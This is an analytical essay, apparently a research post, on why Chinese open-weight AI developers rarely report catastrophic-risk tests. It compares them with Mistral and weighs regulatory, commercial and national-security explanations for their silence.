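Comparing Chinese companies only with others that also lack a framework could hide an effect of being Chinese, because conditions in China may be why the Chinese companies lack one. Mistral looks just like DeepSeek in that comparison, but this doesn't show that being Chinese makes no difference.

Chinese companies' technical reports may lack test results on catastrophic risk because regulators require tests of content and only advise companies about catastrophic risk. Managers would then see little need for a policy on biological weapons or loss of control, and without a policy, the company would have no results to report.

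A hypothetical example shows how the comparison can mislead about causes. Suppose nine of ten Chinese developers and three of ten others have no framework. Suppose also that developers with a framework always report on catastrophic risk and those without one never do, wherever they are based. Then nine in ten Chinese developers don't report, compared with three in ten others.

None of the nine Chinese developers without a framework reports on catastrophic risk, and neither do the three non-Chinese developers without one, so there is no difference between these two groups. But if Chinese conditions are the reason that six more Chinese developers have no framework, those conditions caused the whole gap in reporting. Comparing only developers without a framework would hide that effect, just as comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure would make a blood-pressure drug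 look useless against strokes.

Leaving frameworks out of the comparison can mislead in the other direction. Large, long-established companies may be more likely to write a framework in any country, and the Chinese Seoul signatories are all young. The raw gap would then include an effect of size and age that has nothing to do with China. Separating that effect from any effect of country would require comparing companies of similar size, age and capability, whether or not they have the same kind of framework.

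Some evidence supports the first link in the chain, from Chinese conditions to missing frameworks. In a review of more than 40 policy documents, cited by Zhang and colleagues, Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese labs acknowledged the American practice of testing for dangerous capabilities but had not systematically adopted it. Ignorance is therefore unlikely to explain the missing frameworks. The companies have also had a template since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a model framework for developers. But Chinese conditions can't make a framework impossible, since DeepSeek published its risk policy in December 2026.

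Choosing non-Chinese companies because they have no framework creates another problem, since most of the leading developers outside China had one by 2026 and those without one were unusual. Mistral had promised to publish a framework, and the man who ran it thought the risks were exaggerated. A Chinese company may lack one for a more ordinary reason, such as that few of its domestic competitors have one. Mistral is therefore a poor guide to what DeepSeek would do if it were based in France.

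### The same silence can have different causes

Casper and colleagues give three possible reasons why safeguards are missing from open developers' documents. The developers may not use them, may use them without documenting them, or may be waiting for methods that work. The survey can't show which reason applies, and the reason could differ between companies.

The opinions of Mistral's chief executive plausibly explain why the company's technical reports don't cover catastrophic risks. DeepSeek's reports don't cover them either, but the company reportedly tested for frontier risks and kept the results private, which suggests that someone there took the risks seriously. Mistral might start reporting if its managers changed their minds, while DeepSeek might only need permission or a reason to publish.

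ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) reports that the state institute CAICT tested 15 Chinese coding models in July 2025 and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". The developers of the two high-risk models may have known their ratings without disclosing them in their technical reports, a possibility with no known counterpart at Mistral.

Mistral's record therefore leaves open whether Chinese conditions produced DeepSeek's silence.

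### What each explanation predicts

The regulatory and national-security explanations both point to conditions in China, while the commercial one applies to open developers anywhere. They lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Mistral | Open developers with frameworks | Chinese technical reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory: officials require content tests but only advise on catastrophic risk | Reports more, since it doesn't answer to Chinese regulators | Report more where officials or laws ask for it | Say much about content and little about weapons or hacking |
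| Commercial: tests cost money and warnings attract few customers | Reports little | Also report little, unless another business pays for the tests | Contain mainly results that help to sell the model |
| National-security: admitting a danger could bring trouble at home or abroad | Reports more, since it has no hostile government to fear | Report freely if they trust their governments | Leave out the most alarming abilities, especially hacking |

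### The regulatory explanation

Chinese rules don't govern Mistral's reports, yet it published as little as Chinese developers did. This weakens the case that those rules explain why Chinese developers report so little.

The comparison doesn't rule out a broader version, in which private reports to officials replace public ones. In an interview that ChinAI summarises, the Chinese legal scholar Zhang Linghan said that China's approach to frontier AI doesn't require regular attempts to break a model's safeguards and relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". This version could also apply to Mistral, but it isn't specific to China.

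The evidence from open developers with frameworks is mixed. Meta published its fuller reporting after California's law took effect, but OpenAI tested gpt-oss before then.

Whether a company emphasizes content safety is a separate question from how little it publishes about safety. If a company published twenty pages on offensive content and none on weapons, regulation could explain its choice of subject. But a report with no safety section, such as DeepSeek's for V4, has no emphasis to explain. Most of the newest Chinese flagship documents are like this, so regulation also explains their contents poorly.

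The regulatory explanation accounts much better for what Chinese companies and officials test. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese companies "largely" reflected their regulatory environment. The refusal rates also fit, because the Chinese models did better than Mistral's on a broad test but not on virology. The baseline strengthens the explanation here because Mistral shows how an open model can behave when no regulator has checked its content first.

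In another example, CAICT and the Chinese company Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 model writes before it answers. They found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, which they called a "new type of content security risk". A tester worried about loss of control might have searched the same reasoning for signs that the model was planning to deceive its users. CAICT also considers risks beyond content. One concern in its tests of coding models was how often people without expertise could get a model to write complete attack code.

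Chinese regulation may also reduce reporting indirectly, by giving companies little reason to write a framework. The comparison with Mistral can't test this idea, because Mistral lacks a framework for other reasons. Official silence about catastrophic risk is also no longer the likely mechanism. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version of China's voluntary safety framework focused much more on open models than the first did.

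### The commercial explanation

The baseline strengthens the commercial explanation more than the other two. Mistral and the Chinese developers work under different governments, but they have similar businesses and publish similar documents.

The content of the reports also fits a commercial motive, since companies publish hacking scores that help sales but leave out biology. When Z.ai released GLM-5.3, it presented the model as a help to cyber defenders. Axios reported the company's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were of critical or high severity. Mistral advertised Large 4's hacking skills similarly.

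Open developers with frameworks differed in what they published. Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA published no tests of tampered versions of their open models in Casper and colleagues' survey, as one would expect if nobody was paying for such tests. OpenAI did publish such tests. It could spread the cost across a large closed business, and a delay to gpt-oss would have cost it less than a similar delay would cost Mistral because gpt-oss was not its main product.

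The commercial explanation is weak because it can be made to fit almost any behavior, whether a company stays silent to protect its sales or announces a danger to advertise its model. Testing it requires specifying in advance which companies gain from a warning. One version would be that only a company whose model leads its market gains commercially. That fits Z.ai and Moonshot, which published their clearest warnings with models near the top of the open rankings. It fits OpenAI less well, which concluded in its study that gpt-oss added little to the biological abilities already available.

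Commerce also cannot explain why Chinese models refuse more prohibited requests than Mistral's, because Mistral and the Chinese developers both face price competition. Chinese regulation is the obvious candidate for an explanation.

### The national-security explanation

The baseline is almost no help in testing the national-security explanation, which is that companies with alarming results are afraid to publish them. Nobody outside Mistral knows whether it had such results for Large 3, and it wasn't under comparable pressure from Washington or Beijing. Mistral's silence shows that a thin report can be explained without fear, but not whether fear kept DeepSeek's results private.

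American developers with frameworks report fairly freely, which fits the explanation. But they differ from Chinese developers in so many other ways that this is weak support.

The best evidence about causes comes from the Chinese documents, and for hacking it weighs against the idea that fear of restrictions keeps Chinese developers quiet. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. According to CNAS (2026), the options went as far as barring public release. This gave the companies a clear reason not to advertise danger, since officials might forbid them to publish the weights. Yet about a month later, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with a public warning about its hacking ability.

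The pressure has since become more formal. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* described a possible system of graded controls. By late October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered new export controls, with a headline describing them as "not the end of open weight". Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro around the same time and still published the model's scores on exploiting real software.

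These controls are also too recent to explain the earlier silence. Z.ai published its GLM-5 report in February 2026, and Webster inferred in August that officials had not regarded the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. If companies were hiding dangers to protect those releases, they may have overestimated how much officials would object.

Fear of disclosure could still explain why no Chinese flagship document reports that a model helps people work with dangerous viruses. A company can present a hacking score as good news because defenders need the same skills, but a biology result like this would be much harder to present favorably. The hacking disclosures therefore don't show that companies would be equally open about biology. However, companies may not have run the biology tests, which would explain the gap just as well.

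### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A document stating a company's reasons would be stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. A record of a manager rejecting a biology test because of its cost would support the commercial explanation. An official's instruction to remove a hacking score would support the national-security explanation, and a legal memo advising the company to report only on content, because the regulator asks about nothing else, would support the regulatory one. The closest evidence so far comes from interviews with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, in which he gives his opinion of the risks but not his reason for leaving out a particular test.

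DeepSeek now has a risk policy. If it publishes biology test results with its next flagship model, that would favour the framework view. But if it announces only that the model passed its internal review, it has probably run the tests and something is discouraging it from publishing the results. That would favour fear or private reporting to officials as the explanation, rather than cost, since the company would already have paid for the tests.

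A new Chinese standard could test the regulatory explanation. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs a standards group that first met in March 2026. At that meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026). If such a group produced a standard on biological risk and regulators began to enforce it, companies might run the tests but file the results privately. Regulation would then explain the testing but not the lack of public reporting. If results also began to appear in technical reports, the earlier lack of a requirement would look like a much more important reason for their absence.

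The export controls offer a test of the national-security explanation. If Z.ai and Moonshot stop publishing hacking scores once the controls apply, while their models keep improving and Mistral keeps publishing its scores, the most natural explanation would be that they fear the controls.

The baseline also needs more companies. Someone could check whether LG, AI21, the Technology Innovation Institute and similar developers reported biology and hacking tests for their newest models. If half of all comparable developers outside China reported such tests, finding one that did not would be no surprise, but finding ten in a row would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times. That result would suggest that not reporting is normal for open developers without a framework. If most of the ten had published tests, Mistral would be the exception, and the case for a specifically Chinese cause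 would be much stronger.
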